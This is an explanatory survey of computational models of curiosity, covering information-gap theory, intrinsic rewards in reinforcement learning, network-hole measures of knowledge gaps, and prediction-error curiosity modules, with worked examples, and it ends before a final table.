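# Computational models of curiosity: turning an information gap into something an agent can act on

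## Information gaps, and what an agent needs to act on one

Computational models of curiosity are programs that seek information for its own sake, not only for its use in some task. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and psychology build them, some to make artificial agents learn with less guidance and others to test theories of how people and animals explore. In this field, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings, chooses actions and learns from the results. Many of the models start from the idea in psychology that curiosity is a learner's response to noticing an information gap, the difference between what it knows and what it wants to know.

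The idea of an information gap is easy to apply to a person. Someone who has forgotten an actor's name knows what is missing, is annoyed at not remembering it, and knows that the cast list would include it. A program lacks this knowledge and motivation unless its designer supplies them in a form the program can compute.

### Curiosity as a felt gap

William James described gaps in knowledge in his 1890 *Principles of Psychology*. He had watched cattle and alligators approach a strange object, bolt, and approach again, and he thought this instinctive excitement at novelty was the root of human curiosity. But he thought scientific curiosity probably had no connection to that instinct. He wrote that the "philosophic brain responds to an inconsistency or a gap in its knowledge," much as a musical brain responds to a discord.

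Daniel Berlyne, the psychologist who did most to make curiosity a subject of experiments in the 1950s and 1960s, drew two distinctions that are still in use. *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (Kidd and Hayden, 2015) explains both with examples. The first is between perceptual curiosity, which drives an animal towards new stimuli and fades as they become familiar, and epistemic curiosity, which is a desire for knowledge and which Berlyne thought was mostly human. The second is between specific curiosity, the desire for one particular piece of information, and diversive curiosity, a general desire for stimulation, such as the one boredom produces. Monkeys show specific curiosity when they work at a mechanical puzzle without a food reward, and rats show diversive curiosity when they have nothing to do and explore unfamiliar parts of a maze.

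The modern form of the gap idea comes from the economist George Loewenstein. In *The psychology of curiosity*, Loewenstein (1994) argued that earlier theories could not explain why people look for things to be curious about, or which situations make them curious. He said they also overlooked that curiosity is intense and brief, goes with impulsive behaviour, and tends to disappoint when satisfied. He proposed that curiosity is a "cognitively induced deprivation", something like hunger, which begins when a person perceives a gap in knowledge or understanding. In the passage that Wilson (2024) quotes in *Curiosity and information-seeking behaviour*, the gap produces this feeling only when the person's attention is on it, and the person then seeks the missing information to reduce or end the feeling.

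The gap can widen or narrow because both a person's knowledge and the level of knowledge they aspire to can change. *The Wick in the Candle of Learning* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2009), which Loewenstein co-authored, explains that on this theory a little knowledge sharply raises the level a person aspires to, so a small "priming dose" of information widens the gap. As the person learns more, they catch up and their curiosity falls. Curiosity should be weakest in people who know nothing about a question and in people who are sure of the answer.

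Kang and colleagues tested this on 19 students at the California Institute of Technology. Each student read 40 trivia questions, guessed the answers silently, and rated both their curiosity and their confidence in the guess. If P is the confidence, from 0 to 1, then P(1 − P) is a simple measure of uncertainty that is zero at either extreme and largest, at 0.25, when P is one half. Curiosity peaked at a confidence of about one half and correlated with P(1 − P) at 0.44, which accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The curve is also weak evidence for the gap theory in particular. In *The Curious U*, Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) count seven theories that predict or imply the same rise and fall. Some of them are based on learning speed or on conflict between responses, and don't require a feeling of deprivation.

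### Learning from reward

To get from a feeling to a program, designers of curious agents mostly use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward. The task reward (the literature also says extrinsic reward) is the score that the environment or the designer gives for doing the task, such as points in a game. The agent tries to maximise its discounted return, the sum of present and future rewards with later ones counting for less:

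Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return. A value function gives the return the agent can expect from each situation if it keeps acting as it does now. Many learning algorithms improve their estimates of these values from experience and then favour actions that lead to situations of higher value.

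An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value may never find out that another action is better. It therefore faces a conflict between exploitation, which uses what it already knows, and exploration, which tries something else to learn more. Psychologists study this conflict with bandit tasks, named after slot machines. In the version Kidd and Hayden describe, a player chooses among four options whose payoffs drift without notice, so even a player who has found the best option benefits from trying the others now and then. People do this by choosing partly at random, taking an option more often the better it looks. They also explore more when they have more turns left to use what they learn.

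Much of this exploration would not count as curiosity in the strict sense, because later winnings make up for the reward given up to get the information. In a variant of the task, however, people tended to prefer options with unfamiliar pictures, even though the pictures had no bearing on the payoffs. Researchers describe this tendency as a novelty bonus, an amount added to an option's expected reward because the option is new.

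Ordinary exploration fails when the task reward is sparse, meaning that almost every step gives zero reward. For example, a maze might have twenty junctions with two ways to turn at each, a single reward at the exit, and a rule that any wrong turn sends the agent back to the start. An agent that turns at random has about one chance in a million of getting through per attempt. Until it reaches the exit, it gets no reward, so its value estimates give it no reason to prefer one turn over another. In their survey of the field, *From Psychological Curiosity to Artificial Curiosity*, Sun, Qian and Miao (2022) note that steady feedback is often expensive or impossible to provide in navigation and robotic manipulation.

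### Paying for information

The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, a score the agent computes for itself from what it observes or learns. The simplest way to use one is to add it in:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The designer sets the weight β. In the maze, an intrinsic reward of 0.1 for each junction the agent reaches for the first time gives it something to learn from on the first correct turn. A designer can also leave out the task reward, so that the agent acts on the intrinsic reward alone. This is useful when no task exists yet, or when the designer wants to know how much the agent can learn from curiosity alone. The learning algorithm can stay the same in both cases. The task reward is stable, since reaching the exit is worth 1 on every visit, but most intrinsic rewards shrink as the agent learns, so it has to keep updating its value estimates.

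Some experiments support treating information as a kind of reward. Kang and colleagues found that people spent more of a scarce supply of tokens, or waited longer, for answers they were more curious about. Marvin and Shohamy (2016), in *Curiosity and Reward*, also found that people were more willing to wait when they were more curious, though participants rated their curiosity only after the waiting task, when they had already seen some of the answers. The animal evidence does not depend on ratings. In experiments that Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer (2017) review in *Motivated Cognition*, monkeys had an even chance of a large or a small reward and could first look at one of two cues, only one of which revealed which reward was coming. The monkeys preferred the informative cue even though their choice did not affect the reward, and in a later study they gave up a little juice to see it.

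Kidd and Hayden warn against inferring too much from such behaviour, because a monkey may mistakenly believe that the information will be useful, and an observer can't tell. An artificial agent doesn't pose this problem, because anyone can read its reward function. But someone has to write that function first, and Gottlieb and colleagues think the hard part is choosing what the internal reward should measure.

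### Two levers

A small example shows why the choice matters. An agent can pull either of two levers, and each pull shows heads or tails but gives no reward. Lever A works like a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, but the agent doesn't know this and starts by treating every probability of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Lever B works like a coin that the agent knows is fair.

The task reward is zero whatever the agent does, so it gives no reason to prefer either lever. A curious person would presumably pull A until it was clear how it behaved, then lose interest, and would see no point in pulling B at all. A good intrinsic reward should produce the same behaviour. But the two levers look alike at the start, when the agent predicts heads with probability one half for each.

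Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For outcomes x with probabilities p(x), it is

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes allow; a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x) / p(x)]

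If p is an old belief and q the belief that replaces it, the divergence of q from p measures the size of the change. It is 0.53 bits for an agent that moves from expecting heads half the time to expecting heads 90% of the time, and zero for an agent whose prediction stays the same. The divergence also depends on the direction of the change, so moving from 90% back to one half gives 0.74 bits.

Given the agent's starting belief, the rules of probability imply that after seeing h heads in n pulls of lever A, it should expect heads on the next pull with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). The table shows a run in which heads come up exactly as often as the true bias predicts.

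| Pulls of lever A | Heads seen | Predicted chance of heads | Entropy of the next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| 10 | 9 | 83% | 0.65 bits |
| 100 | 90 | 89% | 0.49 bits |
| Without limit | 90% of pulls | 90% | 0.47 bits |

For lever B the prediction remains 50% and the entropy remains 1 bit, however often the agent pulls.

The uncertainty about lever A therefore has two parts. Data can remove 0.53 bits of it, called reducible or epistemic uncertainty. The other 0.47 bits are irreducible, or aleatoric, because even an agent that knows the exact bias cannot be sure how the next pull will land. Lever B has 1 bit of irreducible uncertainty and no reducible uncertainty. Calculating the split for lever A this way requires knowing its true bias. The agent doesn't know the bias, so it has to estimate in advance how much it can learn.

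### What the theory leaves to the programmer

Loewenstein's account explains why a person at the levers might be curious, but it does not determine what the agent should do, because it leaves four things unspecified.

To act on an information gap, an agent needs a way to represent what it does not know. In a trivia experiment, the experimenter provides this by showing people the question on a screen. The agent at lever A could hold a question with a list of possible answers, a spread of belief over biases, or only a running record of its prediction errors. Ten and colleagues note that psychologists have measured knowledge by confidence, competence, complexity, surprise and time of exposure, among other things, but these measures can give different results at the levers. Before the first pull, the agent has had equal exposure to both levers and is equally unsure of the next result from each,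 so only its belief about the bias distinguishes them.

An agent also needs a measure of the gap's size. According to the engineer Boris Smus, in a summary also titled *The Psychology of Curiosity*, Loewenstein suggested measuring the gap in bits of information, from what a person knows up to a reference point that marks what the person wants to know. Both the absolute and the relative size matter. Someone who can name four of the five Pacific states of the US feels the missing one more than someone who can name 49 of all 50 states. Smus adds that research on people often doesn't require a precise measure, because the researcher can ask them how curious they are. An agent needs an exact number. The most common formal choice is entropy, as Buyalskaya and Camerer observe in *The neuroeconomics of epistemic curiosity*, but it fails for the levers if the agent applies it to the next result, because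 lever B always scores a full bit while lever A's score falls towards 0.47. Kang and colleagues' P(1 − P) fails in the same way, with 0.25 for B and a value for A that falls towards 0.09. These measures suit trivia because a trivia question has one fixed answer, and hearing it ends the uncertainty. Each pull of lever B ends one uncertainty, but the next pull brings another just like it, so the lever is a simple example of what researchers call a noisy TV.

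The agent then has to work out what would close the gap. Marvin and Shohamy note Loewenstein's view that people are more curious when they think the available information is likely to resolve their uncertainty, but a program also needs a way to estimate that likelihood. It has to predict, before acting, that pulling A will teach it something about A and that pulling B will teach it nothing. Outside a toy world, many things are impossible to learn, and Gottlieb and colleagues argue that an agent that values all information equally will collect isolated pieces of it and discover almost no useful structure. An agent that wants a particular answer must also know where to find it.

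The last thing to specify is how the gap affects the agent's next action. Suppose lever B began to give a reward of 0.1 per pull, and the agent's intrinsic reward for the next pull of A was 0.2. Looking one step ahead, the agent should pull A only if β, the weight on intrinsic reward, is above 0.5, but the psychology doesn't determine β. It is also unclear whether the intrinsic reward should be positive or negative. Treating curiosity literally as a deprivation would mean penalizing the agent at every step for each gap it has noticed, and it could then do well by never noticing any. Loewenstein raised the same objection to earlier theories of curiosity, which he said gave people no reason to seek it out. Noordewier (2020) finds that curious people have two motives, to end the discomfort of not knowing and to discover something new. Designers of curious agents mostly use the second, giving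 the agent a positive reward when it meets or learns something new, so that it has a reason to look for gaps.

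## Writing a gap down: questions with uncertain answers and holes in a network

Two groups of researchers have defined an information gap mathematically. Russell Golman and George Loewenstein, at Carnegie Mellon University, describe it as a question with several possible answers, while a group at the University of Pennsylvania describes it as a hole in a network of connected ideas. A program can compute with either definition, but the two often differ on what is missing.

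### Activated questions

Most of what people don't know never bothers them, because the question has never crossed their mind. A program that stores a probability for every possible state of the world can't distinguish questions that have come to mind from those that haven't, since it is uncertain about almost everything all the time. Golman and Loewenstein's *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom* draws this distinction by building its model out of questions. A person may know the answer to a question, have the question and a set of possible answers in mind, or be unaware of the question. A question is activated if it is in mind and latent if it isn't.

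An information gap is an activated question whose answer the person doesn't know. A bird-watcher who has never noticed a certain songbird has no gap about its name until they see the bird and wonder what it is.

For a program, this amounts to a list of activated questions. Each has a set of possible answers, a probability for each answer, and an attention weight, which is a number for how much the question is on the agent's mind. Golman and Loewenstein's fuller paper, *Information Gaps* (2018), combines these in a utility function, a formula for how good it is to be in a given state of mind:

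U = Σₓ p(x)v(x) + Σᵢ wᵢ [ Σₐ pᵢ(a)vᵢ(a) − H(pᵢ) ]

The first sum is ordinary expected utility. Each material outcome x, such as winning some money, has a probability p(x) and a value v(x). The second sum runs over the activated questions. For question i, wᵢ is the attention weight, pᵢ(a) is the probability the person gives to answer a, and vᵢ(a) is how pleasant or unpleasant it is to believe that a is true, apart from any practical consequences. H(pᵢ) is the entropy of the person's beliefs about the answer. It is subtracted because uncertainty is unpleasant, and more so when the person is thinking about the question.

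In this formula, curiosity is the gain a person expects from learning the answer. If attention stays the same, that gain is w × H, attention times entropy. Learning the answer brings the entropy to zero, and it leaves the pleasantness term unchanged on average because the person's own probabilities determine how often they expect each answer. Ten and colleagues summarize the theory with this product, though they note that Golman and Loewenstein did not write curiosity this way. They also point out its similarity to a formula of Berlyne's, in which curiosity depends on the entropy of a person's competing responses multiplied by the average strength of those responses.

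If attention never changed, the formula would make every answer worth having. People do avoid some answers, such as the results of medical tests, and the theory explains this by letting attention rise when the news arrives. If learning the answer raises the weight from w to w′, the expected gain becomes

wH + (w′ − w) × (average pleasantness of the answers)

Suppose a test has two equally likely results, so that H is 1 bit, and that w is 1 and w′ is 2. If the average pleasantness of the results is −1.5, the gain is 1 − 1.5, or −0.5. The person is curious but prefers not to know. Golman and Loewenstein therefore define curiosity as a motive that other motives can outweigh, and distinguish it from the act of looking something up.

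In the model, attention to a question increases with its importance, its salience and surprise. Importance depends on how much better or worse off one answer would leave the person than another. Salience depends on the surroundings, such as whether someone has just asked the question aloud. Surprise is how far new information has moved the person's beliefs, measured by KL divergence.

### Getting close to the answer

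Accounts of Loewenstein's theory differ on how curiosity changes as a person nears an answer. According to *Piquing Curiosity*, a study of states resembling déjà vu, the theory holds that curiosity grows as the perceived gap shrinks. According to *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity*, the theory holds that curiosity peaks at a moderate gap, an idea Kang and colleagues tested. With attention fixed, w × H fits neither account, because it is largest when the person knows least.

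Suppose someone tries to remember which of four actors played a part, and all four seem equally likely. The entropy is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. A clue that rules out two of them leaves 1 bit. Curiosity then falls by half if attention stays the same, and rises only if attention more than doubles.

Surprise can make a clue raise curiosity even though the clue reduces uncertainty. The clue moves the person's beliefs from four equally likely answers to two, a KL divergence of 1 bit. In the theory, surprise raises attention by an unspecified amount, so this calculation assumes that attention is a fixed part s plus the surprise in bits. Curiosity, which is attention multiplied by the remaining uncertainty in bits, is then 2s before the clue and s + 1 after it. It rises if s is below 1 (from 1 to 1.5 when s is 0.5, for example) and falls if s is above 1. Under this rule, a first clue makes people more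 curious about questions they had hardly been thinking about and less curious about questions that already occupied them.

With more clues, the result depends on how long the surprise lasts. The next table starts from 16 equally likely answers, with s at 0.5, and each clue rules out half of the remaining answers.

| Clues | Answers left | Entropy | Curiosity if attention is fixed | Curiosity if only the latest surprise counts | Curiosity if surprise adds up |
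|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 4 bits | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 8 | 3 bits | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 bits | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If surprise adds up, the model produces the familiar rise and fall in curiosity. Ten and colleagues explain that curve similarly, since new knowledge can make a belief less uncertain while drawing more attention to it. But even in the last column, curiosity is already falling when two answers are left, so under this rule it does not keep growing until the answer is known.

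A reference point can also explain how curiosity rises while the discomfort of the gap falls. Golman and Loewenstein compare an activated question to a goal, which makes a person dissatisfied with where they are and also moves them to reach it. People often feel the last step to a goal more than an earlier step of the same size. Suppose the discomfort of being g bits short were the square root of g. The person with four possible actors, who is 2 bits short, would start at 1.41, drop to 1.00 after the clue, and reach 0 on learning the answer. The first bit would relieve only 0.41 and the second 1.00. This person would pay more for the last clue than for the first, so an experimenter who measured curiosity by what people pay would see it rise. Loewenstein's own explanation was that people's attention shifts from what they know to what they are missing. Someone who knows 3 of the 50 US state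 capitals thinks of those three, while someone who knows 47 thinks of the three they don't know.

Data on single episodes of curiosity don't follow one simple curve either. Hsiung et al. (2023) had people watch line drawings take shape, guess what each would show, and choose whether to keep watching. The relation between curiosity and confidence depended on how varied people's guesses about a drawing were and on whether the guess was right. When viewers could choose a spoiler that would end their uncertainty at once, the more curious ones tended to keep watching the drawing instead. This is hard to explain with a model in which uncertainty is only unpleasant, because the spoiler would end the discomfort soonest.

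### Where the questions come from

A programmer could implement all of this given the list of activated questions, but the model doesn't produce that list. It mostly treats salience as a property of the surroundings and predicts what a person will want to know once a question is in mind.

The two levers show that the agent's behavior depends on which questions are on the list. If the activated question is how the next pull will land, w × H has the same flaw as plain entropy and keeps the agent at lever B, the fair coin. If the question is the lever's chance of heads, with eleven possible answers from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, lever A starts with about 3.5 bits of entropy and lever B with none, so the agent studies A and ignores B. Both questions fit the model equally well, so the designer has to know which one to ask.

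The minus sign in the formula also brings back the problem that an agent does best by never noticing a gap, since answering a question only recovers the utility lost by activating it. Golman and Loewenstein reply that awareness of meaningful questions is itself a source of utility, so a bird-watcher who discovers a new bird and then learns its name ends up better off. They call this gain the utility of wisdom, meaning awareness combined with knowledge. The utility function above has no term for this gain, and they argue for it mainly from introspection, because an experimenter can't easily offer someone the choice of whether to become aware of a question.

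They connect this with Berlyne's distinction between specific curiosity, which aims to fill a gap, and diversive curiosity, which aims to open new ones. Their theory covers specific curiosity, and they acknowledge that it makes no predictions about what causes diversive curiosity or how strong it is. Ten and colleagues find a similar omission in three mathematical theories of how a curious learner should divide its time. All three start from a fixed, known set of tasks, so they don't cover a learner that discovers a new task or a new side to an old one.

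### Gaps as holes in a network

The Pennsylvania group looks for gaps in the structure of what a person has already learned. *Curiosity as filling, compressing, and reconfiguring knowledge networks* (Patankar, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) represents a person's knowledge as a graph, a set of points (called nodes) with links between some of them. Each node is a Wikipedia page the person has visited, and two nodes are linked if there is a hyperlink between their pages. The graph grows one node at a time as the person visits new pages.

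Gaps in this picture are topological cavities, or holes. The simplest kind is a break between parts of the graph that no chain of links connects, such as a cluster of pages about birds and a cluster about tax law. The second kind is a loop around an empty space, as when page A links to B, B to C, C to D and D back to A, with no link across the middle. Three pages that all link to each other don't form a hole, because the method treats every such triangle as filled in. The third kind is a void, a hollow space enclosed by triangles.

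Mathematicians count these holes with Betti numbers, written β₀ for the separate parts, β₁ for the loops and β₂ for the voids. For loops the count is

β₁ = links − nodes + separate parts − independent triangles

where a triangle is independent if the others don't already account for it. The ring of four pages has 4 links, 4 nodes, one part and no triangles, so β₁ is 4 − 4 + 1 − 0, or one loop. What happens when the person reads a fifth page depends on which of the four it links to.

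| The fifth page links to | Links | Nodes | Triangles | Loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One page of the ring | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Two neighbouring pages | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Two opposite pages | 6 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| All four pages | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0 |

Only the last page fills the hole. The page that links two opposite corners splits the hole into two. Reading can't add a link between two pages the person has already visited, because Wikipedia's editors decide which links exist. The person can fill a hole only by finding more pages that link to the pages around it in the right way.

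Compression progress theory, which comes from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, leads to a different measure on the same graph. It holds that curiosity is a drive to find ever shorter descriptions of what one knows. To measure how far a graph can be shortened, Patankar and colleagues imagine a walker that moves along links at random. The entropy of its next step, averaged over the nodes, is

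H = −Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₂ Pᵢⱼ

where πᵢ is the share of time the walker spends at node i and Pᵢⱼ is its chance of moving from i to j. A page with two onward links contributes 1 bit and a page with eight contributes 3. Grouping pages into clusters and recording only the walker's current cluster lowers the amount of information per step. Compressibility is the largest reduction that grouping can achieve, averaged over every possible number of clusters. It is high for graphs made of tight groups, which are full of triangles and so tend to have few loops.

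### Do people fill the holes?

Patankar and colleagues applied these measures to the Wikipedia browsing histories of 149 people, and to networks of concepts in 30 subjects such as calculus, economics and linguistics, ordered by the year each concept originated. For comparison, they made 25 scrambled copies of every network, keeping the number of links each page had but changing where the links went. If people try to fill gaps, their networks should have fewer holes than the scrambled ones.

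The results were mixed. The real networks of both kinds had fewer separate parts and fewer loops than the scrambled copies, as the theory predicts, but they had more voids. The total number of holes of every kind rose as people read more. Individuals' networks were clearly more compressible than the copies at every stage, but for whole subjects the difference was small and disappeared in later stages.

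The shortage of loops is weak evidence that people want to fill gaps. Hyperlinks tend to join pages on related subjects, so any group of related pages will contain many triangles, and scrambling the links breaks up most of them. A reader who clicked on links without curiosity would probably also collect fewer loops than a scrambled network has. Comparing readers' paths with aimless walks through the real Wikipedia would test the theory more directly.

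In the same study, Patankar and colleagues propose a third theory, in which curious people keep their knowledge flexible so that they can rearrange it later. They model ideas as joints and links as rigid rods. A square of four rods can fold into a diamond, but a triangle can't change shape. The ring of four pages is therefore a gap to fill under information gap theory but a useful source of flexibility under this one, and we can't tell from the graph alone which it is.

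### Agents that look for holes

In *Intrinsically Motivated Graph Exploration Using Network Theories of Human Curiosity*, an overlapping team (Patankar, Ouellet and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to explore graphs with no task reward. At each step the agent moves from its latest node to an unvisited neighbour or, if there is none, to any unvisited neighbour of the part it has explored. One reward is β₁, the number of loops in the visited part of the graph, and the other is that part's compressibility.

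The loop reward therefore rewards an agent for having gaps. An agent that opens a loop at step 4 of a ten-step walk and leaves it open gains a point on each of the seven steps from 4 to 10, and loses the remaining points if it fills the loop sooner. This is the reverse of the drive Loewenstein described. Patankar and colleagues justify the choice with the finding that the number of loops grows as people explore, but in the 2022 study, the evidence offered for information gap theory was that this number grew more slowly than in scrambled networks. In Golman and Loewenstein's terms, the reward is closer to diversive curiosity, which their theory leaves out. The compressibility reward also departs from the theory behind it, since it is based on the level of compressibility at each step, while the theory concerns improvement in compressibility.

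For each node it could visit next, the agent forms the graph it would have after the visit and passes that graph to a graph neural network, which computes a description of each node by repeatedly combining it with the descriptions of its neighbours. Each node's initial description consists of five numbers: how many links it has, and the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of that count among its neighbours. The agent has no information about what any node contains. The network estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it makes that visit and then continues as well as it can. Training adjusts the network so that each estimate comes closer to the reward the agent receives for the step plus the network's estimate for the following step. Early in training, the agent makes many random moves so that it sees a variety of graphs.

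The team trained agents on four types of artificial graph, using 100 graphs of each type for training and 10 for the final test. Each graph had 50 nodes. The table compares the trained agents with a walker that moves at random and a greedy walker that calculates the reward for every possible next step and takes the highest. The numbers are average total rewards over ten steps.

| How the graph forms | Loops: random | Loops: greedy | Loops: trained | Compressibility: random | Compressibility: greedy | Compressibility: trained |
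|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links join nearby points | 0.31 | 1.50 | 2.31 | 8.61 | 9.62 | 9.27 |
| A ring with some links moved | 1.14 | 2.71 | 3.30 | 7.12 | 7.67 | 7.17 |
| New nodes prefer popular ones | 7.59 | 19.33 | 21.97 | 6.93 | 8.67 | 8.56 |
| Links are random | 9.20 | 25.20 | 24.06 | 6.77 | 8.26 | 7.88 |

Training helped most with loops. The trained agent beat the greedy walker on three of the four types of graph, including by 54% on the type where links join nearby points. Planning matters here because no loop can exist until the agent has visited at least four nodes, so a walker that looks only one step ahead can't tell a good start from a bad one. A poorly chosen step can also close several loops at once.

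For compressibility, the greedy walker did best on every type of graph, and the trained agent barely improved on random movement on the ring graphs. Patankar and colleagues explain that a single step seldom changes compressibility much, because an agent inside a tight group of nodes will probably stay in that group whichever way it goes.

The agents also coped with graphs unlike those in training. After learning on 50-node graphs, the loop agent kept its lead over the greedy walker in graphs up to a hundred times larger, and the compressibility agent averaged 9.4 against the greedy walker's 10. The trained network's computing time grows in proportion to the number of visited nodes, while the time for an exact calculation grows with the square of that number for loops and the cube for compressibility.

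These scores all measure how much of a reward an agent collects after training on that same reward. They show that an agent can learn to find loops, but not that an agent with many loops knows more about its graph than one with few, because the experiments never required the agents to predict or answer anything.

### Predicting what people choose

A second set of experiments tested whether the rewards capture anything about human exploration. It used people's choices of films on MovieLens, books on Amazon, and articles in Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. The baseline was PageRank, which scores a node by how often a random walker arrives there. Patankar and colleagues made two further versions in which the trained agents steered the walker, one towards nodes that would open loops and the other towards nodes that would raise compressibility.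 They then combined all three scores, choosing the weights on one part of the data and testing on the rest.

With both kinds of steering, the ranking of the item a person actually chose next improved by 7.9% for films, 9.6% for books and 32.2% for Wikispeedia. With loops alone, it improved by 4.2%, 5.4% and 2.9%, though the margin of error on the last figure is as large as the figure itself. The graph's shape therefore helps somewhat to predict what people look at next. It is less clear whether this reflects curiosity, because by far the largest improvement came from Wikispeedia, where players are trying to reach a target and can't wander freely. Also, the only condition on the weights was that their squares add up to 1, which allows negative values, so an improvement could come from people avoiding the pages that open loops.

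### Is filling a hole the same as answering a question?

Ten and colleagues think the two kinds of gap are "conceptually and formally distinct" and that nobody has worked out how they correspond. The ring of four pages shows the difference. An agent could ask whether any page links to all four. If it thinks the chance is 30%, the entropy of the question is 0.88 bits. If it then searches the whole encyclopedia and finds no such page, the entropy falls to zero, but the hole is still there, and an agent with the loop reward would keep getting reward for it. Some holes are part of how a subject is arranged, and they remain even when an agent knows everything about them.

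Some questions leave no hole in the network. The actor's name may be on a page the person has visited but not read carefully, and rereading it wouldn't change any links. A graph that records only which pages link to which contains no possible answers or probabilities, so it can't represent uncertainty between two names or a false belief about who played the part.

Ten and colleagues trace another definition to the psychologist Kou Murayama, which treats a gap as a missing link between two ideas. This comes closer to a question, because the agent can ask whether the two ideas are related and look for evidence either way. The answer is yes or no, so the agent's uncertainty about it is at most 1 bit of entropy.

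Holes may be more useful as a source of questions than as a measure of how much an agent doesn't know. In Golman and Loewenstein's model, something has to activate a question, and a program can detect an unfilled loop without knowing what the pages say. The agent could ask whether anything connects the parts of each new loop, assign probabilities to the possible answers, and drop the question once it had searched enough. It would still need to learn those probabilities from experience and estimate how much a search was likely to change them.

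## Surprise and novelty as stand-ins for a gap

An agent has to find a question or a hole in its knowledge before it can act on one, which takes work. Most designers of curious agents have used a simpler signal, a number that the agent computes from each observation as it arrives. Surprise measures how badly the agent's world model, its learned predictor of what follows from its actions, predicted the observation. Novelty measures how rarely the agent has met the situation or one like it. Neither number identifies a missing answer, so designers have to assume that the agent has a gap wherever it predicts badly, if they use surprise, or wherever it has seldom been, if they use novelty.

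Surprise and novelty can differ. *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) defines both for simulated agents. Surprise depends on how unlikely the new situation was, given the previous situation and the action, while novelty depends only on how often the agent has been in the new situation. If an agent opens a cupboard and finds itself in its own kitchen, surprise is high but novelty is low. When it first walks into a room that it has already seen through a window, the situation is novel but not very surprising.

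### Rewarding bad predictions

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the first well-known system of this kind in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). It had two neural networks: a controller that chose actions and a world model that predicted what the agent would observe next. The controller received a reward whenever the observation differed from the prediction.

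Schmidhuber described the intended cycle in a second paper from the same year, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). The controller learns to reach situations that the model predicts badly. The model trains on those situations and improves, so the reward there shrinks. The controller then gets "bored" and turns to something still unpredictable. In the implementation, an extra output of the world model learned to predict the size of the model's own error, and the controller learned actions that raised this predicted error.

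*Learning One Abstract Bit at a Time* (2022), a later paper from Schmidhuber's group, describes this early system as one that invents and answers questions. Each action amounts to asking what will happen next, and the world model predicts the answer. The designer doesn't have to provide a list of questions, but the agent can ask only about the next observation.

### Predicting only what matters to the agent

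Schmidhuber's idea became popular again when Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, adapted it to agents that see through images. Predicting every pixel of the next image would spend most of an agent's effort on irrelevant detail. In their example, an agent watching leaves move in a breeze can't predict where each leaf will be, so its prediction error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it. They wanted the agent to predict only the things it controls and the things that can affect it, such as a car driven by someone else.

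Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module does this in four steps:

1. An encoder network turns the current observation sₜ into a list of 288 numbers, its features, written φ(sₜ). It does the same for the next observation, sₜ₊₁.
2. An inverse model looks at both sets of features and guesses which action aₜ the agent took between them. The encoder and the inverse model train together to make this guess more accurate.
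3. A forward model takes φ(sₜ) and the action and predicts the next features. The prediction is φ̂(sₜ₊₁).
4. The agent receives an intrinsic reward in proportion to the forward model's error:

rₜ = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

The double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, and η sets the scale of the reward.

The inverse model shapes the features. The position of a leaf doesn't help predict whether the agent turned left or right, so the encoder isn't trained to represent it. The inverse model also rules out a trivial solution. If the encoder turned every image into the same 288 numbers, the forward model would never be wrong, but the inverse model could not work out which action the agent took.

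Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a 3-D maze after replacing 40% of the agent's view with white noise. The agent still learned to reach the goal, while a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse than it had without the noise. But Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) observe in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that the features may omit something important that the agent can't immediately affect.

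### What surprise consists of

If an agent gave an outcome x the probability p(x), its surprise on seeing x is −log₂ p(x). Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 1 bit, and tails on a coin that the agent expects to land heads 90% of the time has a surprise of 3.3 bits. The squared error in the curiosity module equals surprise, apart from constants, if the model's error distribution is a bell curve of fixed width.

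Let θ stand for how the world works, which the agent doesn't know. At lever A, the coin-like lever with an unknown bias, θ is the chance of heads. Let p(x|θ) be the probability the agent would give to x if it knew θ. Then for every θ,

−log p(x) = log [p(x|θ) / p(x)] − log p(x|θ)

because the two terms in p(x|θ) cancel. Now average both sides over the outcomes and the values of θ that the agent considers possible. The left side becomes the expected surprise, which is the entropy of the agent's prediction. By Bayes' rule, the ratio p(x|θ)/p(x) equals the agent's belief in θ after seeing x divided by its belief before. The average of its logarithm is therefore the expected information gain, the KL divergence of the new belief from the old one. The last term becomes the entropy that would remain if the agent knew θ. So

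expected surprise = expected information gain + irreducible entropy

Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* for agents whose actions change their situation, provided the agents update their beliefs exactly as the rules of probability require.

The table applies the formula to the two levers, using the same run of results for lever A as before. All figures are in bits per pull.

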